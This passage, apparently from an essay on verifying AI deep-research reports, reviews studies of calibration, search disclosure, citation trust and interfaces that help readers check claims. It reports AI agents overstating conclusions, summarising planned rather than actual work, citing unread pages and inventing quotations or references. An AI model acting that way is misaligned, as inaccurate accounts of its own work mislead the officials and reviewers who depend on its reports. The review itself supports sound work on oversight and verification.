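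$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in group $b$. Suppose an agent makes ten claims with 90% confidence and ten with 60%, and six in each group are true. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.15.

Calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, is hard to measure in a report, which rarely gives a confidence level for each claim and has no answer key. Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, therefore built an agent that divides a report into smaller questions. A search model answers each question and states its confidence in the answer. On a set of difficult search questions, this model had a normalised calibration error of 0.34, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for GPT-4.1.

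The improvement over Claude is small, and all these models were poorly calibrated. The test also covered separate answers rather than finished reports. In the full system, GPT-4o writes the report and could state a doubtful answer firmly. The closest evidence on whole reports comes from Singha Roy and colleagues, who found that many of the reports' conclusions were materially stronger than the sources supported. They compared the wording with the evidence and did not test whether the conclusions were true.

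Even a confidence figure for each claim could mislead. In the system that Yuan and colleagues built, confidence reflects how well the collected evidence supports an answer, not the chance that the answer is right. If an agent reads three brochures that agree, it might report high confidence even if their shared claim is wrong. *DualStake* (2026) trains agents to state their confidence in the evidence and in the answer separately. Such an agent might report high confidence in the evidence that electric buses saved money in flat cities, but low confidence in the answer that they would save money in this town.

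Without such figures, readers have to rely on wording. *RIGOURATE* (2026) found that scientific papers that overstated their claims more also used more words such as "will", "guaranteed", "completely" and "exactly". The official could check sentences with these words first. However, Copilot's hedged but one-sided answers show that cautious wording isn't proof of care. If an agent puts "may" in every sentence, the official can't tell the doubtful claims from the solid ones.

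### Disclosing the search

Xiao and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a report alone why its evidence is skewed. The search may not have returned a document, or the agent may not have opened it or may have stopped too soon. Azime and colleagues observed that Google's agent read many relevant sources that its reports never mentioned.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of LLM judges, shows how natural an omission can look. In one example, an agent had found a review and a study suggesting that a more stimulating environment reduced inflammation in ageing mice. The researchers deleted both findings from the agent's notes and left a statement that the search had mostly returned other material. The altered notes still seem honest because the agent appears to admit a gap. Only a record of the search results would show that it had found the evidence.

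In a systematic review, medical researchers try to find and assess all the research on a question. They usually follow a reporting checklist called PRISMA. Under the 2020 version, they should report the full search strategy for every database, the date of each search, the rules for including studies, and the number of records excluded at each stage. They should also list studies that seemed to qualify but were excluded, and explain why. Other researchers can then repeat the search or challenge an exclusion.

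A deep research agent could provide a similar record. For the bus report, it might look like this:

| What the agent discloses | Example | What the official could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and dates | 24 queries, none mentioning hills | The agent never looked for evidence on steep routes |
| Rules for choosing sources | English-language pages only | Reports by many Nordic bus operators are missing |
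| Pages found, opened and cited | 240 found, 31 opened, 22 cited | The agent judged most pages by their titles and excerpts |
| Sources rejected, with reasons | Northern operator: "only one season of data" | One season may be better than none |
| Searches that found nothing | Waiting time for a grid upgrade | Someone should call the grid company |

Software should automatically record an agent's queries and the pages it visits, because the agent's account of its search may be wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents' summaries could match the original plan more closely than the work the agents had done. An agent's reasons for rejecting a source are harder to verify, since the model may make them up afterwards, but a reader can still open the rejected page and judge whether the reason makes sense.

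A complete log would be too long for most readers. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that agents should link each important claim to its evidence and show contradictions, not just list their actions. A one-page summary, with the full log also available, would probably suit the council better.

The record should also include pages the agent tried to open but couldn't. Xiao and colleagues show how much these could matter. Let $\rho$ be the share of relevant documents that the agent can't reach, and $\theta_+$ the average score of the others on the scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). The average for all the documents then lies between

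$$(1-\rho)\,\theta_+ - \rho \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\rho)\,\theta_+ + \rho$$

Suppose two of ten relevant pages on electric buses are behind paywalls and the other eight average 0.15, slightly in favour of the purchase. The average for all ten could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.32, so the two missing pages could turn it against the purchase. On the open web, the official can't know how many relevant pages exist. But if the agent lists two operators' reports that it couldn't open, the official can at least ask the operators for copies.

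## What readers trust, what they check and which formats help

A list of pages the agent couldn't open is useful only if the official reads it and calls the operators. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people handle AI errors and separated skepticism (recognising that a claim may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). One doesn't guarantee the next, so the official might doubt a savings figure but use it anyway because the council meets in an hour, or check the figure and miss the error.

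### Links and trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were at most three sentences long. Some people saw no citations, some one and some five. The citations led either to pages that a search engine had returned for the answer or to random pages from other people's questions.

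People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. According to the paper's summary, even random citations raised trust, but not when people checked them. Trust averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations people had checked and 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance.

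*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment in which 4,927 adults in the United States saw summaries from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime. Adding references raised trust by 0.091 points on a 7-point scale, a small effect. People shown references spent about six seconds longer on each answer, which is hardly enough time to open a page and read it.

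Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.021 points, which again could be due to chance, and they concluded that references create trust even when they are invalid. But people who never opened the bad link had no reason to lower their rating. The result shows that readers overlook an occasional bad link, but the study didn't test whether they would trust a report full of them.

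### Links and reliance

Higher trust would be harmful if it led people to accept more wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people to answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model, and varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included links. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

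Links can therefore raise overall trust and still protect readers from wrong claims. Suppose 80 of a report's 100 claims are right. Without links, a reader accepts 70% of the right claims and 70% of the wrong ones. With links, the reader accepts 80% of the right claims and 55% of the wrong ones. The total accepted rises from 70 to 75, so a survey would show higher trust, but the number of wrong claims accepted falls from 14 to 11.

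This works only if the linked pages are informative. In an earlier part of the same study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and found that they relied less on its wrong answers when the sources contained helpful information. Research reports often cite pages that are on topic but don't settle the claim, and these would probably help much less.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People noticed this too, and relied less on those answers. Contradictions are much harder to notice between distant pages of a long report than within a paragraph.

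### How often people look at the sources

Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a citation, which displayed its web address, as checking it. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one during the session. Those who checked also trusted the answers less, but the experiment can't show whether they checked because they already had doubts or began to doubt after checking.

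People may look at sources more when they have to use them. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. An AI agent responded to their questions with cited answers of about 400 words. They had to ask at least four questions and cite at least four different sources, but on average they opened fewer than one source per answer.

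In one version, moving the mouse over a citation showed a card with the page's title and a short excerpt. On average, people who used this version opened a source 1.2 times in the whole session and included 5.4 citations in their essays, so they must have cited most of their sources after seeing only the card. Research agents do much the same when they cite pages after reading only search excerpts.

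Trained researchers don't always check references. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 94 researchers about references in academic papers, and 41.5% said they pasted reference entries into their papers without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 76.7% didn't check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one, although 41% of the AI users said they often came across invented references.

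Respondents were describing their own habits and probably overstated how careful they are. The survey also didn't cover deep research reports. A researcher who pastes in a reference may already know the paper, whereas the official has seen none of the report's sources before. We therefore can't use the survey to estimate how often people check AI reports, but it is a reason not to assume that experts do so routinely.

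*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) found that participants had few set procedures for checking citations, even though they increasingly had reasons to distrust them. They wanted AI to help but were reluctant to leave the checking to it because they weren't sure its verdicts would be reliable.

### Errors that got past the checkers

Xu and colleagues also looked for invalid references in peer-reviewed papers. Their software examined 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, published between 2020 and 2025. It flagged 2,530 references, which a team of 16 people spent about a month checking by hand. The team found 739 invalid references in 604 papers. One reference with a wrong title appeared in 16 papers, which suggests that authors copy references from each other.

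The share of papers with an invalid reference rose to 1.61% in 2025, from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but Xu and colleagues couldn't prove that AI had produced any particular reference. Careless copying caused errors like these long before language models existed.

Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for filing documents with case citations that an AI had invented. The courts faulted the lawyers for not verifying their work and didn't accept the tool's error as an excuse. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

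Invented case citations are probably more likely to be discovered than invented references in a paper, because the opposing side has a strong reason to look them up. The bus report may have no reader with such a reason. The council might assume that the official checked it, and the official might trust it because it has 90 citations.

### What users notice when they are asked to look

*DeepTRACE* grew out of a usability study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2025), in which domain experts tried generative search engines on technical and opinion questions. The experts identified 16 common failures and suggested design changes. Their complaints concerned the relevance and variety of sources, the accuracy and clarity of citations, and the balance and tone of answers. Consistent with these complaints, the later audit found that some systems listed many links they never cited in the text, which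 could make an answer seem better supported than it was.

A study like this can show what frustrates users, but experts asked to find faults will notice more than a busy official. To find out whether a different format would help, researchers have to give people answers with known errors and count how many errors they catch, which few of the tests below did.

To check a claim, a reader has to pick it out, find the passage behind it, judge whether the passage supports it, and consider whether other evidence counts against the claim. Each format makes only some of these steps easier.

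### Links by sentence or phrase

A link directly after each claim shows readers which source is cited for it. If a sentence says that electric buses cost more to buy, cost less to run and recover the difference within ten years, a single link at the end could refer to any of the three claims. Even with separate links, readers have to open each page and find the passage.

The experiments on trust and reliance compared answers with links to answers without them, so they don't show whether placing links more precisely helps readers find errors. He and Liu came closer to testing this by varying where the details of each source appeared: behind a button, on a card beside the mouse pointer, in a list below each answer, or in a sidebar level with the citation. None of these layouts changed how much people trusted the answers.

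The layout did affect which sources people used. People with the list below each answer used it much less after the fourth answer, although they kept writing as before. He and Liu think scrolling back to old lists became too much trouble. This finding rests on a minority of participants, because most had finished by then. But a 25-page report with all its references at the end would pose the same problem on a larger scale.

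### The supporting passage beside the claim

If the report displays the relevant passage next to the claim, the reader doesn't have to open the page and search it. He and Liu's sidebar did a simple version of this by showing a title and a short excerpt for each source. *PageGuide* (2026), a browser extension, instead takes readers from a numbered reference in the answer to highlighted text on the source page.

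As the number of citations rose, essays written with the sidebar scored better for combining sources and relying on facts, while scores with the other layouts mostly stayed flat or fell. With few citations, the sidebar seemed to make the essays worse, perhaps because it divided people's attention. A language model graded the essays, which were only about 120 words long, and the study didn't measure whether the writers spotted false claims.

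A passage can also mislead if the software cuts it badly. In the bus example, an excerpt that begins "each electric bus saved $20,000 a year" would seem to support the agent's figure. But it leaves out the words before it, "On flat routes in mild weather", which show that the figure doesn't apply to the town. The software should therefore show the sentences around each excerpt and link to the full page.

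The model may also quote text that isn't on the page. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) used a language model to pick out the evidence behind a web agent's answers. Reviewers accepted 446 of the 532 excerpts, or 84%. Some of the others came from the model's own reasoning instead of the page. Software could prevent this by rejecting any excerpt that doesn't match the page word for word.

### Layers that open step by step

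A layered report starts with its conclusion and lets the reader open the evidence in stages. This mainly makes it easier to decide what to read. In a report on electric buses, for example, the reader can skip the history and go straight to the savings.

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Gradients*, built a tool that does this for single sentences in AI answers about scientific research. Clicking on a sentence splits it into separate claims. For each claim, the reader can see how many excerpts support or contradict it, then read the excerpts, then open the full paper with the passage highlighted. If an excerpt only reports what another paper found, the reader can often open the relevant passage from that paper too.

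The researchers tested the tool on 15 graduate and medical students. Each student examined one claim with the tool and another with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers, spending ten minutes on each. One of the claims came from an answer about whether ChatGPT makes people's ideas less diverse. The students then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence, and a grader marked the rewrites without knowing whether the student had used the tool or the chatbot.

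Claims that students had examined with the layered tool received an average grade of 4.00, compared with 2.87 for the others. They also scored higher for factual correctness (4.13 compared with 3.07). Six of the eight rewritten claims that took account of evidence on both sides came from students using the layered tool.

The students also remembered more of the evidence, answering 51% of the recall questions correctly compared with 17%. But Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was unfair, because they had chosen the questions from evidence that the layered tool displayed. The rewritten claims are better evidence for the tool, and they show a real improvement in understanding, which most studies of formats don't. However, a single grader marked them, and the students had been told to examine the claim, whereas the official would have to decide to open the layers.

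The top layer of a report should state any assumption that could reverse the recommendation, because a reader might not open the other layers. For example, a council member might read that electric buses will save $800,000 a year but miss the most important condition, that the routes are flat, if it appears two clicks down.

### Evidence tables

An evidence table sets out what each source found and under what conditions, so the reader can compare sources without keeping several pages in mind. For the savings on buses, it might look like this:

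| Source | Routes and weather | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's brochure | Not stated | Highest saving per bus per year | $25,000 |
| City study | Flat, mild | Average saving per bus per year, before chargers | $20,000 |
| Northern operator | Hilly, cold | Loss of range in one winter | One third |

The official could see from this that no source measured savings on cold, hilly routes. That gap is very hard to notice when the three sources are in different paragraphs, each with an accurate citation.

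The column on what each figure measures matters most. OpenAI's sample report on language learning also had a table, but it put figures from different survey questions in one column as if they measured the same thing. A table like that is worse than prose, because the layout makes readers more likely to compare numbers that aren't comparable.

The tool that Kambhamettu and colleagues built counts the excerpts for and against each claim, much like a simple evidence table. One student said this made both sides easier to see, whereas with the chatbot they had to think of critical questions themselves. But only seven of the 15 students used the filter to show the contradicting evidence. The students also tested this feature together with all the others, so we can't tell how much a table would help by itself.

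### Marks on doubtful claims

Readers can check a report faster if unsupported or disputed claims are marked, because they can see where to look first. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested such marks with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Their tool divides a chatbot's answer into claims, matches them with evidence from a set of papers, and marks any claim without support. It also displays claims that appear in the papers but not in the answer, which ordinary citations can't do.

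Participants had to improve two 300-word drafts that an AI had written about plans for bases on Mars. They could question a chatbot about four papers on the subject, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary citations that opened the quoted passage. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft people kept:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{words added, removed or replaced}}{\text{words in the longer version}}$$

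The formula ignores minor words such as "the". If someone replaces 75 of a draft's 300 remaining words, reliance is 0.75.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The marks made people trust the AI less, but people kept just as much of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a crowded new interface left people with less time and attention for editing. The marks also appeared on the chatbot's answers, not on the draft, so people had to apply their doubts about the answers to the draft themselves.

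The measure also gives little weight to short corrections, even important ones. Someone who corrects the size of a Mars crew changes a single word, so their reliance stays close to 1 even if that was the draft's only serious error. The study shows that the marks didn't lead people to rewrite more, but they may have led them to correct more errors.

Li and Aral tested a different kind of mark, colour that showed the model's confidence in parts of an answer. It lowered trust by 0.157 points, and people spent about five seconds less on each answer. Readers should ideally look more closely at an answer they trust less, but these readers seem to have left it sooner. Trust fell even when some of the colouring indicated high confidence.

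General warnings seem to do even less. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, showing medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how readily they took its advice on diagnoses. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better, and helped them find errors in three kinds of task. So the council would probably find "This report's savings come from flat cities" more useful than "AI can make mistakes".

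### When a mark replaces checking

Marks can help even when they are often wrong, as long as the reader uses them to choose what to check. Suppose 36 of the bus report's 90 citations are unsound and the official has time to check nine. Choosing at random, the official would find about 3.6 unsound citations on average. If an LLM judge flags 90% of the unsound citations and 30% of the sound ones, the official would find about 6 by checking nine of the flagged citations. If the judge flags only 40% of the unsound citations and still flags 30% of the sound ones, the official would find about 4.2.

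The weak judge misses most of the unsound citations, and if each of these has a green tick, the official might accept them with more confidence than if there were no marks at all. The new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested had a similar effect on people who missed an error.

A tick is also ambiguous. "Verified" might mean that the link opens, that the page is on topic or that it supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues found that nearly all of an agent's links may open even when many of the pages don't support the claims. A product could therefore truthfully tick nearly every citation even if half of them didn't support the claims. It would be safer to say what was checked, as in "the page opens, but nobody has checked the figure".

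### Tracing an answer back to its pages

Interactive tracing lets a reader follow an answer back through the agent's work without searching a long log. It can also reveal errors that citations don't show, such as a search in the wrong place.

HANSEL does this for agents that carry out tasks on websites. In the 96 runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the agents visited about five pages per task, but only about two mattered for the answer. HANSEL picks out the important pages and opens them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and search terms. In one task, the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A user could immediately see the mistake and correct the location.

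In the test, 14 people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong, and could correct any they thought were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and ordinary source links for the other four, with the agent's full log available each time. For the answers they got right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL, compared with 168 seconds with links.

Participants also felt that HANSEL made them much better at finding problems, rating it 4.00 out of 5 for this, compared with 2.57 for the ordinary display. But when the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right one in 19 of 28 attempts with HANSEL (67.9%) and 17 of 28 without it (60.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. HANSEL saved time by making evidence quicker to reach, but it didn't clearly help people catch more errors.

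HANSEL also missed about one in seven of the pages that human reviewers considered important, so a reader who looks only at the pages it selects could miss the one with the error. No trace can include a page that the agent never opened. For the bus report, a trace would be more helpful if it also included the searches, because the official might notice that none of them mentioned hills.

*InterDeepResearch* applies tracing to research reports, but its developers didn't count how many errors users found with it.

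### From short answers to long reports

These experiments used texts far shorter than a typical deep research report:

| Study | What people had to judge | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Answers of up to three sentences | Trust and looking at citations |
| Li and Aral | Single search summaries | Trust and time spent |
| Kim and colleagues | Single factual answers | Reliance on right and wrong answers |
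| He and Liu | Answers of about 400 words | Use of sources, trust and essay quality |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | One claim at a time | Accuracy of rewritten claims |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Drafts of about 300 words | Trust and amount of editing |
| Zhang and colleagues | Single answers from a web agent | Time and corrected answers |

A long report gives readers more chances to find an error, since checking even a small random sample of its claims will usually reveal a wrong one. But readers might check a smaller share of a long report than of a short answer because they get tired. A trial with three-sentence answers can't show which effect is stronger.

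Long reports also contain errors that checking one claim at a time won't reveal, such as a savings estimate that ignores the loss of winter range. A sidebar could show a source that fully supports each figure without revealing the conflict. PaperTrail's list of omitted claims and the columns of an evidence table address this kind of error, but neither has been tested the way the layered tool has.

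Readers will also have to choose where to use the more thorough formats. The students had ten minutes per claim with the layered tool. At that rate, checking 90 claims would take 15 hours, while checking only the four behind the bus recommendation would take 40 minutes.
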